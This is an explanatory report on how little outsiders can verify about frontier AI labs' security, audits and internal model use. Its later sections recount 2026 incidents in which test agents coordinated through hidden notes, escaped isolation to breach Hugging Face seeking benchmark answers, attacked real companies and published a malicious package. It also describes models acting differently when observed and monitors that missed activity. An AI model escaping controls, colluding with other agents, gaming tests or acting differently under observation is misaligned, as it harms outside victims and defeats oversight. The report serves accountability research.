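# What outside observers cannot verify about frontier AI lab operations

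## What outsiders can see of a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are well-known examples. These companies train their models in private, under rules they largely set themselves, and most of what outsiders know about the work comes from the companies.

Many outsiders still have to judge that work. Raters grade the labs mainly on public information and questionnaires, as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Evaluators test a lab's models or review its risk assessments, usually by agreement with the lab. Journalists look for what a lab has not announced. Regulators have to enforce laws, investors and insurers have to price risk, and hospitals and ministries have to decide whether to build on a model.

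When buyers cannot tell careful labs from careless ones, the market has no way to reward the careful ones, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A careless lab can make similar claims while spending less on precautions. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood.

Governments are not much better informed than other outsiders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, policymakers sometimes make decisions without information that developers have about a model's training data, the safety problems that arose during development and its scores on internal tests. The gap is widest when a lab uses a model internally, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*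 (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Officials cannot demand documents from a company unless they know that the law covers it.

One standard for judging a lab is operational adequacy, which means that a project's command, security, secrecy, purpose, safety thinking and resources are sufficient for building very powerful AI safely. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), written in 2017, sets out the criteria. MIRI believed then that no existing project met all six. Bensinger (2022) writes in *July 2022 Newsletter* that a project building artificial general intelligence probably needs all six to have a realistic chance of preventing catastrophe. MIRI is far more pessimistic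 than the labs, but even readers who doubt its list may want to know which items outsiders could check.

### How evidence gets out

Most of the evidence consists of documents that the labs choose to publish. A safety framework is a lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is published with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. The lab chooses the contents and usually the publication date, and it writes the document even where a law requires one. Brundage and colleagues note that these documents often omit the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more widely, and whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. System cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, so readers cannot follow up with them. Written commitments still have some value as evidence, because a company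 that breaks one risks exposure by its staff or a court.

Anyone with an account can test a released model. Testers choose what to ask and when, but the lab decides which model they get. Labs keep many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An outsider who finds that the flagship behaves well has learned little about the others, and Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of assuming otherwise "portfolio blindness". The public version can also change under the same name when the lab adds a tool, loosens a filter or routes requests differently, so a finding may be out of date within days.

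A model may also treat its testers differently from other people. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model was dealing with. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI labs the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

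Other facts come out against the lab's wishes, through leaks, lawsuits, break-ins and staff who speak publicly. The lab doesn't control when this happens, and which facts emerge depends largely on chance. A leaker knows one team's work, and a thief may publish nothing. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have had research secrets stolen, and think it likely that many similar cases never became public. Lawsuits are more systematic, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But only documents relevant to the dispute emerge, and the developer starts with most of the advantages. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of imbalance, including the model itself, the training data, records of design decisions and logs of how a system behaves in use.

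Finally, outsiders can see the findings of people with access, who are still few. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and evaluations typically ran under confidential contracts. The contract determines how the lab and the evaluator share control over what is disclosed and when. For the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI. METR drew its own conclusions, and no company could veto the public report. But each company approved which of its non-public facts could appear, and until then it could leave the exercise without any announcement. METR also acknowledged that it had sometimes held back unflattering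 claims that were hard to defend and had little relevance to the main assessment.

Outsiders may get more access. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### The same-public-record test

For some questions, this evidence is almost useless, however much of it there is. To identify those questions, imagine two labs that are alike except that one meets a given criterion and the other does not. If both would leave the same public record, public evidence cannot show whether a lab meets that criterion.

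The reasoning is ordinary probability. An observer starts with some odds that a lab meets the criterion. After reading the record, the observer should multiply those odds by the ratio

P(this record, if the lab meets the criterion) ÷ P(this record, if it does not).

If evidence is equally likely whether or not a lab keeps a rule, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an observer who was 70 per cent confident that the lab keeps the rule stays at 70 per cent. The ratio is seldom exactly 1, and the further it is from 1, the more the observer's confidence should change. Suppose that one in twenty labs that break a rule are publicly caught each year, and that no lab that keeps the rule ever is. A year without scandal then has a ratio of 1 to 0.95, which moves the observer from 70 per cent to about 71. A leaked memo that proved a breach would take the same observer to zero, so public evidence can, by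 luck, refute a claim that it could never have confirmed.

A lab can require two people to approve any copying of its model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its new security measures describes a similar control. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic's shorter announcement names the measure as one of more than 100 security controls.

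Two labs could both publish that description and control access to their weights very differently. At one, every route to the weights might run through the approval system, while at the other a handful of engineers have an older route around it and approvers accept requests without reading them. Outsiders could not tell the labs apart from their published documents or from their models' answers, which do not depend on who may copy the files. They would learn of the difference only if someone who knew about the old route disclosed it, or if someone noticed a theft.

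Anthropic's report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. This disclosure is candid, but readers cannot tell whether any of the exceptions concerned the model weights. Anthropic also says that outside audits produced important suggestions for the design of its controls, but does not say what they were.

The same question is fairly routine for an auditor with access, who can compare the log of copies with the log of approvals, ask for the list of exceptions, interview the approvers, and try to fetch the weights from a single account.

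In a dispute over Anthropic's security, outsiders could not check how well the machines holding its model weights were protected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably not meeting its published security commitment, because executives at the cloud providers that host its models could give a team physical access to those machines. An Anthropic employee replied that the protections covered all cloud environments, but could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka remained sceptical of an assurance that rested on the company's word, though he granted that verifiable details might also help attackers. Much of the remaining argument was about whether a cloud provider's employees count as "insiders", a group the commitment partly excluded, which anyone could debate from the published text.

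### Three grades of checkability

Questions about a lab fall into three grades, according to what it would take to answer them.

- Checkable from public evidence: a lab that meets the criterion and a lab that does not leave different public records. Whether a lab has a published safety framework is a question of this grade, and so is whether its released model refuses a particular dangerous request.
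- Checkable only with access: the public records match, but logs, internal documents and interviews would tell the labs apart. The two-person rule belongs here. So does whether a lab followed its own release procedure for a given model.
- Not settled even with access: a thorough look inside still leaves serious doubt. Whether a company is hiding a training run from its auditors is one such question at present, and whether its leaders would keep a costly promise under pressure is another.

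Outsiders can get access through the lab's consent or through an inspection right, which is a legal power to demand information, interviews or entry without that consent. The grade is the same either way, but the lab can refuse access that depends on its consent.

Checking compliance with a single rule can involve both easy and hard questions. An auditor can use records to see whether somebody approved each copy of the weights last quarter. It is much harder to tell whether two approvers were working together to steal the weights, because the log would look the same either way. The difficulty also changes over time. A law that compels publication can make public a fact that used to require access, and better tools can let auditors detect hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. In January 2026, they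 judged the highest level, which is meant to catch deliberate deception, infeasible for the time being.

### Why more publication cannot close the gap

Labs could publish much more than they do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of models that labs run internally. Brundage and colleagues also think that companies could and should share more, but they argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many important details are rightly confidential and many others take expertise to interpret.

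The case for confidentiality is strongest in security. A full account of the two-person rule, with the names of the systems and the list of exceptions, would help a thief. For the same reason, labs already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Labs may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, and may publish less about their safeguards as criminals and states find ways to abuse the models. Systems made of many interacting models will be harder to understand from their output. More capable models may also produce deceptive output or deliberately underperform on tests.

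A lab that withholds a passage on security grounds may be protecting its weights or its reputation, and outsiders cannot tell which from the redacted page. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason to let someone independent see the withheld material rather than take the lab's word for it.

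A lab's published documents can be hard to assess without expertise. In one section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section using additional non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reader without METR's expertise, or without the extra material, would have had difficulty reaching that verdict or disputing it. Documents may not be enough even for specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors chiefly need access to people.

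Brundage and colleagues also argue that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed excessive self-certification. But they also cite Enron and Wirecard, which both had auditors, so their examples are also evidence against trusting auditors too much. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in the remedy they propose. The point about confidentiality holds regardless of who makes it, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reaches a similar position while arguing for disclosure, relying on high-level public versions, redacted reports and secure audits to handle sensitive material. Publication is still useful under such an arrangement because an auditor needs a definite claim to check.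 For example, once a lab has put a two-person rule in writing, the auditor can ask to see the approvals.

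## How well model weights are protected

A lab may need a hundred or more controls to protect its model weights, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying. How safe the weights are depends on how those controls work together and who is trying to get past them.

An assessor would first have to find every copy of the weights. A lab loads them onto many machines, often rented from cloud companies, to serve its customers, and researchers need copies for experiments. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected labs to increasingly confine them to data centres. For each location, the assessor needs a list of the people and programs that can read the files, including administrators at the cloud provider.

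The assessor would also want to know how fast data can leave those machines, what triggers an alarm, who reads the logs, and whether someone who can copy the weights can also erase the record of doing so. A background check at hiring reveals little about an engineer whom a foreign government approaches two years later, so it matters whether the lab keeps checking staff as their jobs and access change, and how quickly it revokes access when they leave.

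Nobody can judge how well model weights are protected without specifying the attacker, because defences that reliably stop a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence agency.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating how well model weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

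| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or existing access to the organisation |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
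| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights in its summary of the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker and proposed defensive measures for each security level. They thought SL5, the highest level, was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

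Others have since used the scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard meant to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

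RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale beyond weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, with 44 attack vectors and five matching levels. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An insight can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, while stealing a model requires copying a very large file. A lab could therefore guard its weights well and still lose much of what a rival would need to build a similar model.

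The attacks in each row of the table are also getting easier to mount. Nevo warned that AI would increasingly help adversaries with fewer resources, and *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that models have already broken into outside companies during tests. If a few people with good AI tools can do what once took ten professionals, a lab that doesn't improve its security will fall to a lower level on the scale. An assessment from 2024 is therefore poor evidence of how secure the same lab is in late 2026.

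### What labs publish, and what it proves

The security passages in safety frameworks mostly set targets. When a framework recommends SL3 for a certain kind of model, readers learn how dangerous the lab thinks that model would be if stolen, but not whether the lab's defences would stop a crime syndicate. The speaker in *Security* gave a personal estimate of how secure labs currently are, explaining that nobody states this publicly. Raters who score labs on weight security have to work from much the same documents.

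Security certifications at least involve an outside auditor. The two that companies advertise most often are SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and Anthropic and OpenAI hold both.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes the system it wants examined and lists its controls. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether those controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, typically between three months and a year. The security criteria are compulsory, but others, such as confidentiality and privacy, are optional. The company can exclude its suppliers' controls from the examination, including those of a cloud provider that holds the model weights. Customers can usually read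 the report only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, assigns responsibility for them, chooses controls and reviews how they work. The company sets the scope and may exclude controls on the standard's list if it justifies leaving them out. A certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

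Both certifications are evidence against carelessness, since a lab with no access reviews and no process for departing staff would struggle to pass. But an auditor can certify the product that business customers use without examining the cluster where researchers train the next model. Neither scheme requires anyone to find out whether a well-funded team could steal the weights, so a lab at SL2 and a lab at SL4 could hold the same certificate.

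Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, come closer to a real test. Anthropic runs private programmes on the HackerOne platform for security vulnerabilities and for weaknesses in its models. A bounty is good evidence that a lab wants to hear about flaws, but how well it demonstrates strong defences depends on facts that labs seldom publish, such as how many skilled people took part, which systems they could attack, what they found and how long the repairs took. Bounty rules also commonly forbid bribing employees or entering buildings, which a state's spies could try.

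Outside observers are left with the lab's own statement that it meets a standard. Such a statement is most informative when the standard is specific enough for a lab to violate, and Anthropic's is the most detailed on record.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to apply stronger protections, called a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), when a model reaches a capability threshold or when Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below one. ASL-2, the baseline, protected the weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing before any of its models required the standard.

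The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights. The policy lists these attackers as hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded them because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That argument is reasonable for a state that uses a stolen model to build weapons, but weaker for one that passes the weights on or studies them to advance its own AI programme.

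On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that ASL-3 was in force, Anthropic narrowed the standard by adding to the attackers it excludes. It now also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request it. RAND lists insiders at SL3, alongside crime syndicates, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. How much the exclusion matters depends on how many people it covers, and Anthropic has not published that number.

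Outsiders can work out only part of how well limits on outbound traffic protect model weights. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described such limits, which make the weights harder to steal by slowing down copying. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief needs about 22 hours to copy them out at 100 megabits per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team longer to notice. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it expected to reach limits, over time, that would make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that it had not yet reached them.

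Outsiders can check this reasoning but not the numbers, because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, the limit on traffic or the volume that triggers an alarm. Outsiders also cannot see whether the limit applies at every cloud provider, and testing it without permission would be a crime. Habryka raised a similar question about physical access to the machines.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The third version separates what the company commits to doing alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular risk reports. Outsiders now have more to read, but they still cannot test the controls that protect model weights.

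### The case for secrecy

A lab has good reasons not to publish details of how it protects its weights. A thief who knew the alarm threshold for data transfers would keep each transfer below it. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people with access to decide whom to approach. Even admitting that it had only reached SL2 could attract attackers who had assumed the lab was better defended.

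Cryptographers answer such arguments with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in the nineteenth century, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a lab whose safety depended on nobody knowing how its controls worked would be badly defended. But a lab, unlike a cipher, has hundreds of systems, some of them only partly repaired on any given day, and many of the disputed details, such as thresholds, names and open exceptions, are closer to the key than to the design. For example, a lab can safely publish that it limits outbound traffic, but it should probably not publish the limit.

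The argument for secrecy is also weaker against the attackers who matter most. A capable state can investigate a lab's defences itself, using time and money that customers, journalists and most regulators lack. Heavy secrecy may therefore leave the public knowing less about those defences than the intelligence agencies it is meant to keep out.

Confidential review by a third party addresses most of the objection. The lab and the reviewer would first agree on an attacker, such as the one in RAND's third row. The reviewer would then examine the controls, much as an auditor could examine the two-person rule, and try to break in as that attacker would. The lab would fix the weaknesses the reviewer found before anything was published. A one-page public version could give the date, the systems covered, the attacker assumed, any groups excluded and the reviewer's conclusion. This page would be of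 little help to a thief, and it would answer the question that a SOC 2 certificate leaves open.

Such a review has drawbacks. The reviewer's files would become a target for attackers because they would describe the lab's weaknesses. A reviewer who depends on the lab for future work may judge it too leniently. Private firms can also imitate a criminal gang far better than they can imitate the best-funded intelligence agencies, so a credible assessment of SL4 or SL5 security would probably need government specialists.

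### What recent incidents revealed

In October 2026 outsiders learned more than usual about the security of two labs.

On 26 October, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the company was working under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which authorises outsiders to test its systems. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models.

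Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to an outside supplier's. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

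Both companies have something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells security and has federal agencies among its customers, and Anthropic's business depends on trust. But they agree that a small new company got into systems that Anthropic did not mean to open. That is weak evidence about the security of the weights, which may be much better protected, as Anthropic maintains. But the messages and transcripts are where RAND expects algorithmic insights to leak. Anthropic's statement that monitoring caught "some" of the activity also leaves open how much it missed.

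OpenAI had a similar experience that summer, when researchers from Hacktron, a three-person startup in its bug bounty program, reached its internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). The repository did not contain model weights, according to 吕's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI found that the team had seen and changed only a limited amount, and paid it $6,500. The company then did a wider review, at one point moving about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and found and fixed some serious problems. Nobody outside could have known in June that those problems existed. The public heard about the intrusion in September, nearly eight weeks after it happened.

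The other October case involved an insider, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the engineer's 9 October arrest. Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room where managers often discussed confidential research and strategy. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, and the company estimates that it had been there for about two days.

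The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, and OpenAI has said it found no proof that source code or customer data was stolen (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a judge granted $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

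The discovery of the device is mixed evidence about OpenAI's security, whoever planted it. Somebody got a recorder into a sensitive room, but staff found it quickly. OpenAI has not said publicly how often it searches such rooms or whether it has ever found another device. The case also shows that weight security is too narrow a measure of a lab's security, because limits on outbound traffic would not have protected a conversation from the recorder.

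### Why few known thefts prove little

No frontier lab has announced that someone stole the weights of its best model, but this is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Copying the weights leaves the original in place and working, so the lab may not notice. The public would learn of a theft only if the lab detected and disclosed it or the thief revealed it, and a state that had stolen a frontier model would have strong reason to keep it secret.

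Labs do not always publicly disclose the security breaches they detect. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff that a hacker had got into an internal discussion forum. The public learned of the breach from *The New York Times* in July 2024.

Poor security also hides its own failures, because a lab with weak defences often has weak monitoring as well. Suppose that a careless lab has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, but that only one such theft in twenty would ever become public. A careful lab has a 2 per cent chance, and its better monitoring means that half of any thefts would come out. The chance of a publicly known theft is then 1 per cent at both labs:

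0.20 × 0.05 = 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01.

A year with no reported theft is equally likely at the careful lab and the careless one, so it gives an observer no reason to trust either more, even though the careless lab is ten times as likely to have lost its model. These numbers are invented. With different ones, such a year would count slightly for or against a lab, and an observer would need to know how good the lab's monitoring is to tell which.

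Even organisations that take security very seriously can be wrong about their own defences. In June 2026 a US official said that one of Anthropic's models had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the tool broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours. The agency declined to comment. Those systems had far more protection than an ordinary company's, and their weaknesses were found because someone with permission looked for them.

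## Unreleased models and their use inside labs

The model a lab most needs to protect is often an unreleased one. Long before a new model is ready for customers, staff can use early versions to write code, run experiments or produce training data for other models while their colleagues are still training and testing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, outsiders could use it only if OpenAI invited them.

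Labs never release some of their models. A lab may build a model purely for research, find it too expensive to run for customers, or judge it too dangerous to sell. It also has an ordinary reason to keep quiet about such models, since rivals would like to know what the models can do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for more openness but concedes that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft.

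The public sees a lab's best model late or never. If a lab uses each model internally for six months before releasing it, its staff have six months' experience with the newest public model on the day it comes out, and may already be using its successor.

### What outsiders would need to know

To judge the risks of internal use, an outsider would need to know which models a lab has, what the lab lets them do without human supervision, how much of its research they carry out, and what has gone wrong.

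Labs do not usually announce models that they have no plans to sell. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such model, comparable in scale to the public GPT-5.6 Sol. The public learned of it because it had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The public also learned of an internal Anthropic research model, about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, after it broke into a company's systems during a test. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

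Labs publish more about how they supervise agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's most autonomous internal agents work in sandboxes (computing environments cut off from other systems) or under a program that screens their actions. Automated reviewers also check changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. OpenAI had monitors for many of its frontier training runs and for "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

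A lab can accurately say that it monitors most internal use and still leave out important exceptions. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that its own monitoring efforts had missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. Readers given only the general description would have had little reason to ask about the tests.

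Labs occasionally publish figures on how much research their models do, often the share of code that AI writes, and each lab uses its own definition. They mostly reported failures as examples in system cards until the summer of 2026, when a series of break-ins led them to publish much more.

### The case for checking models before release

METR argued in January 2025 that a lab can endanger the public merely by possessing or using a powerful AI model. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Testing just before release makes sense for products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars, toys and medical devices, but it comes too late to prevent any of these harms. METR also noted that a lab can end the risk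 from using a model by switching it off, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist.

METR proposed that labs test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and secure and monitor models from then on. It also wanted labs to disclose how they decide whether to build a more powerful model, and it wanted stronger whistleblower protections to give the public some assurance that labs followed their own policies.

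Three months later Apollo Research, another evaluator, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It assumes that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, and describes two ways this could end badly. In one, a lab uses a model with hidden bad aims for AI research. The model helps build its successors and can pass its aims to them, while people check a shrinking share of the work. In the other, a company automates so much of its research that it gets far ahead of everyone else and gains enormous power before governments notice. Apollo proposed extending safety frameworks to internal use, with rules on who may use a system and for what, a body to oversee those decisions, and confidential reports to government.

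There are reasonable objections to requiring labs to test and report on the models they use internally. A few thousand employees are less likely to misuse a model than millions of strangers, and a lab can stop internal use within minutes. A model changes throughout training, so a lab that had to test every version thoroughly would have little time for other work. Detailed reports could also help rivals and thieves. The strength of these objections depends largely on whether models can speed up AI research enough to make internal use more dangerous than public use, and on how carefully labs supervise internal use.

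The evidence on supervision is now fairly bad for the labs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. A model with the same weights can therefore be far more dangerous inside a lab than outside it.

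METR has since acted on its own argument. In a November 2025 progress report, it announced plans to assess whole companies instead of single models (METR, 2025), and it published its *Frontier Risk Report* in 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four labs acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. A typical test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers remove the safeguards that stop public models from hacking so that they can measure the most a model can do. The main remaining protection is the test's isolation from the internet.

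| Lab | When it happened | Who found it | When the lab told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three cases | The earliest in April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| Meta | No date given | Not stated | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google, three cases | May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

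OpenAI's case was the only one in which the models themselves got past the restrictions. Agents in training runs were supposed to work alone and offline, but on 12 May one of them left a note for others in a shared program for storing software packages. By 26 May an agent had used a flaw in that program to reach the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed the program. Staff rebuilt it, unaware of how the agents had been using it, and restarted the tests. Within days agents were again leaving each other messages, and from 10 July they used leaked passwords and unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved.

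Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and on 20 July its staff linked the alarm to the intrusion. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The public did not learn until OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August that a team inside the company had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alarm. The managers who dealt with the crash in July did not know what that team had seen.

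OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and staff found three cases within two days, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before its announcement,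 and neither had noticed anything.

The July search was incomplete because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some. While preparing files for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found no other cases as serious.

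Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in its models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the PyPI case and made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Outsiders could not have corrected that mistake in July because they had neither the full transcripts nor the test setup.

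Meta and Google commented publicly only after journalists had the story. After The Information reported that a Meta model had broken into a company and changed that company's internal systems, Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the security company Irregular, which had also built the environments in Anthropic's cases. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, quotes Meta's promise of a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

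Google had known of the intrusions for about seven weeks. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model had guessed passwords to enter one company's system in May and had used credentials from public repositories to enter two others. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. That view has some merit. Google says that the model stopped when it recognised the targets as real and did no damage, and that the company informed the victims. Businesses do not normally announce every minor intrusion. But TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) notes that Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders cannot ask the victims whether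 they agree.

In August, Google was almost the only leading lab that had not reported a model getting outside its tests. This did not justify giving Google credit, because outside observers could not tell whether its models had stayed inside their tests or Google had not disclosed an incident.

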